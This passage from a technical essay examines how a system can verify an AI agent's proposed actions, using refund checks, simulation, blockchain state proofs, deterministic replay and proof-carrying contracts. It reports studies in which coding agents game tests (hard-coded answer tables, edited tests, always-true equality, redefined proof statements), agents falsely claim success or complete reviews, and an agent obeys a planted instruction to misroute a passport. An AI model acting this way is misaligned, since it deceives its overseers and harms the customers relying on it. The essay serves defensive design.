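Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but a gap can come from inability as well as cheating, because combining features is harder than handling each alone. They describe the database failure as unintentional, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Adding visible tests that combined features didn't reliably reduce the gap. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on a C compiler.

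### When passing the check becomes the goal

One of the rare exploits came from that compiler task. A compiler translates programs into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a table of 2,900 lines, and produced a program that recognised each test and printed the saved answer instead of compiling it. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

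Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose between versions by their visible scores, so it selected the lookup table over the real compiler. A system that generates many candidates and keeps the ones that pass a check will also keep any that get around the check, even if nobody intends that result.

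A producer that writes its own tests can also change them. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 30 of their 249 failed programs. In one, Kimi K3 had calculated the correct expected stress, but its program gave a different value, so it replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguished cheating from inability by altering existing coding tests to contradict the written specification and telling agents that the specification took priority. An agent that follows the specification must fail these tests, so every pass is a violation. On tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76 percent when one expected value was wrong and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests, although the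 instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

The models in that experiment, including GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. A designer can learn more from how the rates changed with the agents' instructions, options and access to the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the short problems with contradictory tests when its instructions were loosely worded, but on 1 percent when they told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the real software bugs, the researchers let agents end the task by flagging it for a person. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 percent, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests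 brought cheating close to zero but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits without hurting ordinary performance, but agents could still write code to recognise the tests.

In the refund case, this is a reason to accept "I could not confirm the return" as a valid result from A. A design that lets A finish only by reporting a pass makes a false pass more likely.

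### Reports of success that did not occur

A can also report success without having checked anything. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents told customers with what the database recorded in 9,876 runs of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The runs used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (35.6 percent) the agent claimed in its final message to have completed the action. One airline agent told a customer that it had processed a 686-dollar refund to the customer's card, but the database had no record of the refund.

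B would want to know what share of the success reports it receives are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or about 7 percent. Advani identified the false claims by matching phrases in the final message, and human readers agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels in a sample of 200.

The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these runs it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3 percent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani doesn't claim that this check caused the difference,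 because only one of the three settings had it and the tasks differed in other ways.

Having another language model read the conversation did little to expose the false claims. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models treated confident closing language as a sign of success, as a customer might.

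Newer models also misreport work they could have finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that were small enough for each model to read in full. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of the reports on those runs, 80.4 percent were misleading because they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Across models, that share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

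Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding on purpose, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test that explanation.

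An agent can also claim too much on the basis of genuine test results. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the classified claims (69.3 percent) overstated success. One agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. After two tests passed, the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but in some cases its code stopped before creating the indexes.

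Sometimes the producer's report describes a different version from the one it submitted. Agents changed 15 finite-element programs after testing them, for example. GPT-5.6 Luna changed a correction for permanent deformation, and the new version produced negative values for a quantity that can only accumulate. In 14 of the 15 cases, the software allowed a submission only if the agent's latest run had ended without an error, but it didn't compare the program the agent had run with the one the agent submitted.

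An admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compares their final reports with records of what they did. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. B can therefore save work by dropping a request when an honest A reports a problem, while still checking the requests that A passes. A hostile A could report false problems to deny customers their refunds.

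Making progress depend on the agent's reports can also stop good work. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested one arrangement in which agents had to announce each stage of a task. The system stopped 22.7 percent of runs because an announcement was missing and 1.6 percent because the agent claimed completion too early. The paper recommends using such reports for diagnosis, but not as the sole authority when the system can work out the state from events it recorded itself. For a refund, B can look for the payment in the bank's records instead of waiting for A to say it went through.

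### The Bybit theft

A display that the producer's side supplies is also a report, and a hostile party can falsify it. On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit held the money in a wallet that required several people to approve a transaction. These signers used Safe{Wallet}, a web interface maintained by another organisation, to prepare transactions and see what they were approving. The signers were the consumer, because Bybit would bear the loss. The interface was on the producer's side, although it is easy to mistake such a tool for the consumer's own.

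According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised malicious transaction. The signers believed they were moving funds from a cold wallet, which stays offline for safety, to a warm wallet that the exchange could use more readily, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers' screen showed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the program that held the funds. Bybit said outside investigators found no sign of a break-in to its own infrastructure.

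The signers trusted that the transaction on the screen was the one they were signing. Requiring several signatures didn't protect them from a false display, because they all relied on the same interface. Their experience with the interface didn't protect them either. NCC Group notes that the malicious code targeted Bybit specifically and let the application work normally until Bybit was about to execute a transaction.

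A signer who knew what the data for a normal transfer looked like would have seen that this data didn't match the transfer on the screen, if they had read it on a separate device that the interface didn't control. But a long string of characters means little to most people. Running the transaction on an independent copy of the blockchain would have shown more plainly that it gave control of the wallet to someone outside Bybit.

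## Running the simulation again on the consumer's side

A consumer that reruns the simulation of a proposed action, as Bybit's signers could have done, no longer relies on the producer's account of what the action would do. But it rarely owns everything the simulation needs, so it still has to trust whoever supplies the rest.

### The procedure

Suppose A has again asked B to refund $120 on order 81. The customer paid $150 for the order and has already been refunded $50.

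1. **Fix the exact action.** B starts from the instruction that would go to the card processor, with the order, amount, currency and card filled in, and stores a digest of it. A's description of the refund plays no part. B still takes the proposal from A, and it depends on its own payment software to send the same instruction later. If a language model turned A's message into that instruction, B depends on the model too.
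2. **Obtain the state.** B reads the record for order 81 and notes the version of the ledger, so that someone can repeat the run. The ledger is B's own, but other parties supplied some of its contents. The bank reports reversed payments, for example, and the warehouse reports returned parcels.
3. **Run the action in isolation.** B applies the refund to a copy of the ledger, using software that has no password for the real card processor. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for agents, shows a careful version of this step. The software computes a candidate state, checks it, and then either adopts it or returns to the previous one. It also records any random values, so that a later run on the same version gives the same result. B still depends on whoever wrote its simulator and on the card processor's account of how refunds work.
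4. **Compare the effects with the rule.** B should look at everything that changed, including effects A didn't mention. The total refunded rises from 50 to 170, which breaks the limit of 150. If the refund also cancelled a subscription, comparing the ledger before and after would reveal that too. B takes the rule from the shop's managers. If the rule requires an approval, B needs that from outside the simulation as well.
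5. **Decide.** B refuses this refund but would allow one of 100 dollars. If the simulator crashes or returns nothing, B has no verdict and shouldn't pay until it gets one. B still relies on the payment system to obey the verdict, and on the ledger not changing before the money goes, which needs safeguards of its own.

### State proofs for a wallet's simulation

B can read its own ledger, but a cryptocurrency wallet on a phone can't hold a full copy of a blockchain such as Ethereum. According to *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a proposal on the Ethereum research forum, most wallets instead send the proposed transaction to a simulation service. The service requests a step-by-step trace of the simulated transaction from a provider, a company that runs a full copy of the chain and answers queries about it. The service then turns the trace into a readable preview.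 Some wallets run the simulation themselves but still take the state and traces from a provider without checking them.

In the proposal's example, an attacker has taken over the simulation service. Bob's wallet shows him a transfer of 50,000 digital dollars to a charity, but the real transaction sends his whole balance to the attacker. Keeping the signing key on a separate hardware device wouldn't help, because the device can confirm that Bob is signing the data it received but not that the preview describes those data correctly.

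The proposed remedy uses the state root, a short fingerprint of all the accounts and stored values on the chain. Every Ethereum block contains one. The network computes it with a Merkle tree, which hashes individual records, then groups of those hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, depends on every record. A Merkle proof contains the other hashes needed to recompute the root from a single record, so anyone who knows the root can confirm that the record is genuine by checking that the result matches.

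The wallet then proceeds as follows:

1. It asks a provider which accounts, programs and stored values the transaction would touch.
2. It asks several providers for the state root of the block on which it will run the simulation.
3. It stops unless they all give the same root.
4. It requests a Merkle proof for each account and stored value on the list.
5. It checks every proof on the user's device.
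6. It runs the transaction on the device, using the verified values.
7. It builds the preview from that run.

A provider that reports a false balance now needs a proof that leads to the agreed root, which it can't produce without breaking the hash function. It can't misreport the transaction's effects either, because the wallet computes them itself. To get a false balance accepted, an attacker would have to control every provider that the wallet queries for the root.

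A forum reader asked why the wallet doesn't have several providers run the transaction and compare their answers. The proposers replied that providers often reserve tracing for paying customers, while even free public servers supply Merkle proofs. They added that agreement among providers doesn't prove that any of them executed the transaction correctly.

The design has a gap because the list of what to fetch comes from one provider. That provider could leave out a value that changes where the money goes and still supply valid proofs for everything on the list. The designers plan to have the wallet check after the run that the transaction read nothing outside the verified list, but they had not yet built this check.

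Requiring unanimity makes the wallet safer but less available. If the wallet asks five providers and each answers 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five answer about 95 percent of the time. Roughly one simulation in 20 fails even though nobody is attacking. The providers may also be less independent than they look, since a handful of companies serve most users, according to the proposal.

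Another commenter described Colibri, a tool that replaces agreement among providers with signatures from a rotating group of Ethereum's validators. An attacker would then have to defeat the network's signatures instead of corrupting a few companies. The wallet would still need a trustworthy starting point and a working server to supply the proofs.

Neither method guarantees that the state will be the same when the transaction runs. Some code also behaves differently in a simulation than in the real run, so a harmless preview doesn't rule out a harmful transaction.

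The method's proposers use it with Safe accounts, the kind that Bybit's signers operated through Safe{Wallet}. State proofs protect against a dishonest provider, but the method might not have protected Bybit, because an altered interface can display a false preview whatever proofs it receives.

### Bundlers that simulate before they pay

Bob simulates a transaction to find out what he would lose. Other parties to the transaction may also have money at risk, and Ethereum has detailed standards for how one of them, the bundler, should protect itself.

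A single key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, and anyone can check its transactions with fixed tests of the signature, the balance and a counter. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* lets a program serve as the account instead, with conditions the owner chooses, such as two signatures for a large payment. The owner sends a request called a user operation to a bundler, which packs several operations into one transaction and pays the network's fee. A shared program then reimburses the bundler from money deposited by the account or by a sponsor called a paymaster. HackerNoon's *A Developer's Guide to Building Next-Gen Smart Wallets With ERC-4337* explains that the bundler bears the cost if an operation passes the bundler's simulation but fails validation on the chain.

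Before it includes an operation, the bundler therefore needs to know whether it will recover its fee. Running each operation in full would take a lot of computation, and attackers could waste it by sending long operations that fail at the last moment. The standard splits each operation into validation, in which the account checks the signature and commits to paying the fee, and execution, in which it carries out the owner's request. The bundler needs to simulate only the validation, because once that succeeds on the chain, the bundler recovers its fee even if the execution fails.

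The bundler validates an operation when it arrives and again when choosing it for a bundle, since other transactions may have invalidated it in the meantime. Before submitting the bundle, the bundler simulates its operations together to catch any that are valid separately but conflict with each other. It removes any that fail and tries again.

Repeating the simulation would be of little use if validation could depend on conditions that constantly change. *ERC-7562* (Weiss, Tirosh and colleagues, 2023) therefore bars validation code from reading the current time, the block number or the network's fee level. Without this restriction, an account could accept an operation only in block 12,345, and the operation would pass the bundler's simulation but fail in a later block. An account that needs a deadline returns it with the validation result, and the bundler compares it with the clock.

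Validation code may read the account's own storage and certain entries elsewhere that belong to the account's address, such as its balance of a particular token. With some exceptions, it may not read storage that many accounts share. The code of any program it uses must also stay the same between the first and second validations.

These limits make it expensive to invalidate many operations at once. An attacker could invalidate thousands of operations with a single change if they all relied on one shared value, but has to make a separate change for each operation that relies on its own storage. Each change costs at least 5,000 gas, Ethereum's unit for the work users pay for, so invalidating 2,000 operations in a block costs at least 10 million gas.

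Paymasters serve many accounts and often need shared storage. The rules allow this if a paymaster locks up a stake, with a recommended value of about 1,000 dollars, for at least a day. Nobody confiscates the stake, but a banned paymaster would have to lock up another one to start again under a new address. Each bundler counts the valid operations it has seen that use the paymaster, *s*, and how many of them reached the chain, *i*. It bans the paymaster if

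⌊*s*/10⌋ > *i* + 50

where the brackets mean rounding down. If a bundler has seen 700 operations and only 15 reached the chain, it bans the paymaster, because 70 is more than 65.

Bundlers also pass operations to one another, and each validates what it receives instead of relying on the sender's check. An operation may fail because the sender was wrong to pass it on, or because the chain has changed since. To tell which, the receiver repeats the validation on the block the sender says it used. If the operation passes there, the receiver drops it and takes no further action. If it fails there too, the receiver disconnects from the sender and blocks it permanently. B could treat A's reports the same way. If A names the version of the ledger it used, B can repeat A's check on that version and learn whether A was out of date or wrong.

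The bundler's simulation protects only the bundler. An operation that empties the owner's account will pass that simulation if the owner signed it and someone has deposited enough for the fee. The owner also needs to simulate the execution, as Bob's wallet does.

A shop could also limit the data its rules use. Suppose a customer paid in euros, and the rule caps refunds in dollars at the current exchange rate. B might simulate a refund just under the cap that is just over it a minute later. If the rule uses the rate recorded with the order, the prediction holds. But some rules have to depend on current conditions, such as a check for available stock before sending a replacement.

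### Repeating a model's computation

As Algithami notes, Ethereum's execution software is deterministic, while a language model can give different answers to the same input. This difference often doesn't matter to B, because once A has asked for 120 dollars on order 81, the request is a fixed input, and B can simulate the refund without knowing how A's model arrived at it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding which step caused an agent to fail, also treats the model's outputs as fixed. It records each one so that it can re-run the ordinary code around the model exactly.

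B has to repeat the model's computation only when the rule concerns that computation. For example, the shop may require a particular fraud-detection model to assess each refund, while A's operator runs the model and reports the result. B can check the report by running the declared model on the recorded input and comparing its output with the reported one. If the operator had secretly used a cheaper model, the outputs would probably differ.

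This comparison is simple only if an honest run always produces the same output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports a test in which researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls random choice, to zero and still got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) and diverged at the 103rd.

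The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that rounding alone doesn't make results vary, since a graphics processor gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication. On a shared server, however, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes with the load. When the researchers used routines that keep the same order for any number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

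According to *DiFR* (2025), a verifier using such routines can run the model once and look for an exact match, provided the hardware and software are also the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the rest of the serving system must also be deterministic, because it controls what input the routines receive and which earlier results they reuse. B can seldom arrange all this for a model that another company hosts. It is easier on B's own machine, since *Causal Agent Replay* found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

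Determinism also slows models down. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that reported slowdowns in deterministic mode are still noticeable for recent systems. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown by generating text the fast way, then verifying it and redoing the text where the verifier finds a mismatch.

If B can't get an exact match, it may have to accept a close one. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, measured how closely nine hosted models repeated their own answers at temperature zero, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The averages ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, while answers from different models averaged 0.114. Replay could expose a substitute for Claude Haiku 4.5 fairly easily, but an honest run of Kimi K2.5 would match only slightly better than a run of a different model. Several of these models now have successors, so the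 spread is more informative than any one score.

If a substitute model gives a detectably different answer to a share *p* of requests, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Zhou calculates that a model that passes 50 checks differs on at most about 9 percent of requests, with 99 percent confidence. This is useful against an operator who saves money by running a cheaper model all the time, but weak against an attacker who needs only a few bad answers, because a model that misbehaves on one request in 1,000 passes all 50 checks about 95 percent of the time.

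Even an exact match shows only that the declared model produced this output from this input. If the model misread the refund policy or followed an instruction that an attacker planted in the input, the replay will repeat the error. B also has to know that the recorded input is authentic, which Zhou's design establishes with the sender's signature. If A received the input from another agent whose work nobody can replay, B learns only that A processed unverified material faithfully.

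Zhou argues that verifying a general computation by repeating it takes at least as much computing as the original run. A system that repeats everything therefore uses at most half its computing for new work, which is one reason some blockchains re-run a result only when somebody challenges it.

### Private inputs and effects outside the system

B can't repeat a calculation without its inputs. Suppose A's operator grants late refunds on medical grounds, based on a doctor's letter that it isn't allowed to share. B can simulate the payment, but not the decision that the customer qualifies. For that, B has to ask for evidence that doesn't reveal the letter, or take somebody's word for it.

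Other actions affect people, whose reactions B can't simulate. If A proposes to email the customer an offer of 60 dollars to settle a complaint, B can check the recipient, the amount and the wording, but no simulation it could build would show whether the email breaks a rule such as "don't anger customers".

An outside service is somewhat easier, because B can have a model guess its response. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that, before clicking "Purchase," asks a model to imagine the resulting page. If the imagined page shows an unintended charge, the agent can revise its plan without acting on the real site. But the imagined page won't show a charge that the model has no reason to predict, so the agent may miss it.

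*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a way to check such guesses with ordinary software. A language model proposes the effects of an action, and the software applies them to a copy of the state and tests them against a required format and a set of constraints. These tests can reject a purchase that leaves a negative balance, but not a plausible prediction that is wrong. By default, the simulator discards effects that fail the tests but keeps the model's accompanying response, so an agent might read that a payment succeeded when the simulated account never changed. A stricter setting records a failure instead.

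A hostile producer can also try to influence a model that simulates the outside service. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested assistants among invented restaurants, shops and airlines, each with its own website, inbox and phone line. The researchers built these businesses instead of having a model imagine every reply, partly because a planted instruction can fool a model that simulates a business. B would face the same danger if text in A's proposal reached the model that predicts the proposal's effects. A hand-built copy avoids this, but it takes more work and covers only the behaviour its builders included.

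### Errors in the simulator

A wrong answer from a simulator can look exactly like a right one. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a sandbox that imitated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contacts. The study tested whether an agent would email people it had no right to contact when a manager pressed it for larger numbers. During pilot runs, the sandbox returned wrong results in four ways, none of which produced an error message:

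- When the agent wrote a search in a form the sandbox didn't recognise, it received an empty list, as if nobody matched.
- When the agent misspelled the name of a field, the sandbox ignored that filter and could return the entire database.
- Every request for a client's portfolio returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't detect its own errors.
- A broad search returned the first fifty records in storage order, and these were the contacts who best met the firm's rules. The agent couldn't reach the people it was supposed to avoid, whatever it intended.

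Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. The storage-order fault had not caused any test to fail, and Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The analysis also had errors, including a summary table that showed zeros for a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in the safeguards the study recommends, which is a reason to be careful with the study's favourable results, but that interest gives no obvious reason to exaggerate faults in the sandbox.

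The same kinds of fault could affect B's check. If B's software uses a misspelled field name to look up earlier refunds and gets an empty list, the total for order 81 starts at zero instead of 50, and the refund of 120 dollars passes. B's simulator should return an error when it can't interpret a query, so B knows it has no verdict. Voroshilov made the sandbox's failures explicit in this way and added a script of 15 checks to run before each experiment.

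Tests of a simulator are useful only for the parts they reach. *CARE* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in a simulated business, counts a branch of a scenario as covered only if a run reached it. For example, an agent that states a delivery status without looking it up never reaches the branch that depends on the lookup. Similarly, even if the simulator makes a hundred correct predictions for card refunds, B still doesn't know whether its predictions for store credit are correct.

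B can keep testing the simulator while using it by comparing its predictions with what happens. *Kepler* (2026) describes a tool that does this for agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. After each move, the tool compares the result with the agent's prediction and cancels the rest of the plan if they differ. The check comes too late to prevent that move, but it stops the agent from continuing with a plan based on a faulty model. If the simulation crashes or predicts nothing, the tool lets the move go ahead, so a mistaken plan can continue. That may be acceptable in a puzzle, but B should hold the refund in either case. After each payment, B should also compare the real ledger with the predicted one and, if they differ, stop further refunds until someone has found the cause.

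## Requiring a proof with each action

When B simulates a refund, it does all the work itself and learns what would happen in one case, on one copy of the ledger. A proof can cover every case the rule applies to. B can have A find the proof and then only has to check it, which is usually much less work.

In arithmetic, too, checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order succeeds at the 24th, which is 89. Someone given 89 and 97 can confirm that they are factors with one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the person who supplied them is honest, because wrong factors would give a wrong product. Similarly, each step of a formal proof has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a fairly small program can check the proof without knowing how anyone found it.

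### Proof-carrying code

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used this asymmetry to let an operating system run code from untrusted sources. Their example is the packet filter, a small program that picks out the network packets an application needs, such as those from one mail server. The filter runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel's memory. The kernel can prevent this by interpreting filters written in a restricted language or by adding a check before each memory access, but both methods slow the processing of every packet.

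With proof-carrying code, the kernel's designers and the filter's author proceed as follows:

1. The designers publish a safety policy. For packet filters, it might let the code read the packet and use a small scratch area but no other memory.
2. The author writes the filter in machine code.
3. The author derives a logical statement from the code and the policy. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy. For an instruction that reads the 20th byte of a packet, the statement would include the claim that the packet has at least 20 bytes whenever the program reaches that instruction.
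4. The author proves the statement with the help of a theorem prover and attaches the proof to the code.
5. The kernel derives the statement again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.
6. If it does, the kernel runs the filter on every packet without further checks.

Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done once per filter. In the online version of the paper, Lee (1996) puts the time to generate a proof at about 5 to 10 seconds, more than a thousand times as long as the check. Sometimes the prover could not finish until the programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic, which the system kept for later proofs. The filters ran faster than those that used the older protections.

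Necula and Lee point out that the kernel needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority. If someone alters the code on its way to the kernel, either the proof no longer matches the code and the kernel rejects the filter, or the proof still matches and the altered filter is also safe. "Safe" means only that the filter obeys the policy, so even a filter that discards every packet is safe.

The effects of machine code follow from the processor's rules, so one proof can cover every run of a filter. A hotel booking is harder to cover with a proof because it depends on companies whose software outsiders can't inspect, and because an agent often chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. A proof about an agent's action therefore needs a model of what each tool might do. Logic alone also can't establish that a past event happened. Proving that a manager approved a refund,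 for example, requires a record from somebody else.

### The travel contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends the idea from code to agents by requiring a separate proof for each tool call. In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent is the producer, and the family is the consumer, with no way to inspect that agent.

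The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that checks its tool calls and carries them out. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both sides verify which software it is running before they sign. It holds the passport and 300 euros in escrow, and the agent can reach the outside world only through the tools that the contract lists. Three clauses must hold at every instant:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
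- Only the consulate may receive the passport.
- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The parties can't easily write a formula for how good a hotel is, so they appoint an expert and treat its rating as the truth. Here the expert is a language model with a prompt they agree on at signing. The contract's goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. Once the agent proves the goal has been met, the Airlock pays the agency the 300 euros without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

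The contract also contains a model of each tool. Let *s* be the state of everything the contract covers when a call starts, and *i* the call's input. The model is a relation *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) that holds for every state *s*′ that might arise during the call, including intermediate states. For a booking capped at *q* euros, the committed total either stays the same or rises by *q*. The model must also allow for changes other people cause during the call, such as a cancellation by a hotel. It may include outcomes that never happen, as long as it includes every outcome that can.

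### The statement that each call must prove

The agent sees only part of the state, which the paper calls the view. To make a call with input *i* after seeing the view *v*, the agent must prove the following statement, called the obligation. For every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and would give the agent the view *v*:

- *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′.
- Every *s*′ for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds satisfies the clauses.

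The call is safe because every outcome must satisfy the clauses. The statement also requires at least one outcome. Without that requirement, a claim about "every outcome" would be true of any call for which the model lists no outcomes, and the agent could get approval for a call that the model doesn't describe. The statement covers every state that fits the view, so the call must be safe whatever the agent can't see.

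The Airlock generates the proof obligation itself from the contract, the tool's model and the view, because an agent that could choose what to prove would choose something easy.

In the paper's session, the agent asks for a rating of Hotel Aurora, which receives an 8, and then proposes to book it for the first night with a cap of 900 euros. Nothing has been spent, so the model allows a committed total of 0 or 900 euros. Both totals are within the 2,000 euro limit and the rating is high enough, so the agent can prove the obligation. The Airlock makes the booking and records 900 euros as committed.

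Suppose the agent proposes a second booking with a cap of 1,200 euros, at a hotel that also has a good rating. (The first booking comes from the paper, and this one is an added illustration.) In the model, the total is 900 if the booking fails and 900 + 1,200 = 2,100 if it succeeds. The obligation includes the claim that 2,100 ≤ 2,000, which is false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock doesn't make the booking. The agent receives an error message and can try again with a cap of 1,100 or less. The hotel might have charged only 1,050, which would have fitted the budget, but the Airlock counts the whole cap because the charge may arrive later.

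A fixed cap of 600 euros a night could also protect the budget, since three nights would cost at most 1,800. But it would refuse a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule using the same information approves only calls whose obligations are true. The obligation is therefore as permissive as a safe check can be, given the tool models and what the agent can see.

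In the session, the agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating. When the expert rates the hotel 5, the agent asks again and gets the recorded 5. Later, it receives a message with a planted instruction to send the passport to an address that doesn't belong to the consulate, and it tries to obey. The Airlock stops both the booking and the disclosure without detecting the commission or the planted instruction, because a false statement has no valid proof, whatever the agent's motive.

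Conditions can also change while the agent prepares its next call. The Airlock therefore keeps running a control step, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. One of the paper's examples is a company that lets an agent run cloud jobs within a budget *B*. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, and *h* the longest time a shutdown can take. The clause is

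*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

which reserves enough money for the shutdown. The control step may wait for a further time *p* only if *b* + *r*(*p* + *h*) ≤ *B*. Suppose the budget is 800 dollars, the bill is 700, the jobs cost up to 10 dollars a minute and a shutdown takes up to 5 minutes. The control step may wait 5 minutes, because 700 + 10 × 10 = 800. If its waiting period is 6 minutes, it must stop the jobs now. An agent's proof also has to remain valid after a stated number of control steps, since some will run between the view and the call.

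### From the clauses to the family's money

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for any sequence of requests and proofs. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The tool models include every state that real execution can reach.
- The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the control step keeps them satisfied.
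- The Airlock follows its specified procedure. In particular, it runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, and runs it only once.

The proof is by induction. The clauses hold at the start, and every later operation is either a control step, which preserves them by assumption, or a call that comes with a proof that it preserves them. So if the clauses hold before an operation, they hold throughout it and when the next one begins. Under the same assumptions, a second theorem shows that a contract of this kind ends in at most one of three ways: the conditions for starting it were missing, the agent proved the goal and the Airlock settled, or the Airlock terminated it for an agreed reason.

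These theorems concern the state as the Airlock's tools report it. To extend them to the family's actual money and passport, Ciliberto and colleagues add two assumptions. Fidelity means the state remains a correct description of the world. Adequacy means the family has the protection it wanted whenever the described state satisfies the clauses.

For payments, they show how to establish both. The Airlock enters each payment's limit in a ledger before asking the payment company to issue it, and never removes the entry. For payment *j*, let *a*<sub>*j*</sub> be the amount charged, *u*<sub>*j*</sub> the limit the company issued and *r*<sub>*j*</sub> the limit in the ledger. If only the Airlock can order payments and the company enforces its limits, then

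*a*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>*j*</sub>

Adding this up over all payments shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The argument would fail if the Airlock waited for receipts before recording payments, because a merchant could charge a payment before it appeared in the ledger.

The seventh assumption, isolation, is that the agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs. Someone can then verify the tool models and the ledger without an agent, and the result applies to every agent, including a hostile one. If the contract has a deadline, the theorem also guarantees that settlement or termination begins by then. It doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip, because an agent can do nothing without breaking any clause.

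A last theorem reduces the work for each new contract. Developers can verify a payment module and a booking module separately and then combine them, as long as running one never causes a change that the other's model excludes.

### What the family trusts instead of the agent

Ciliberto and colleagues write, "The parties no longer need to trust the agent or each other." This claim is right for the clauses, because none of the seven assumptions concerns the agent's ability or intentions. But the family now depends on the proof checker, isolation, the tool models, the contract's wording and the expert, and any of these can fail.

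A sound proof checker can still check the wrong statement. The paper's implementation uses Lean, a system for writing and checking formal proofs that lets users define their own notation. If a submission redefines the text of the obligation to mean "true", the proof becomes trivial and the checker correctly accepts it. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already done this in another Lean submission system. Their remedy is to build the obligation in the checker's internal language, where submitted notation has no effect. They also suggest running several separately written checkers. If all of them must accept the proof, one sound checker is enough to stop a false statement.

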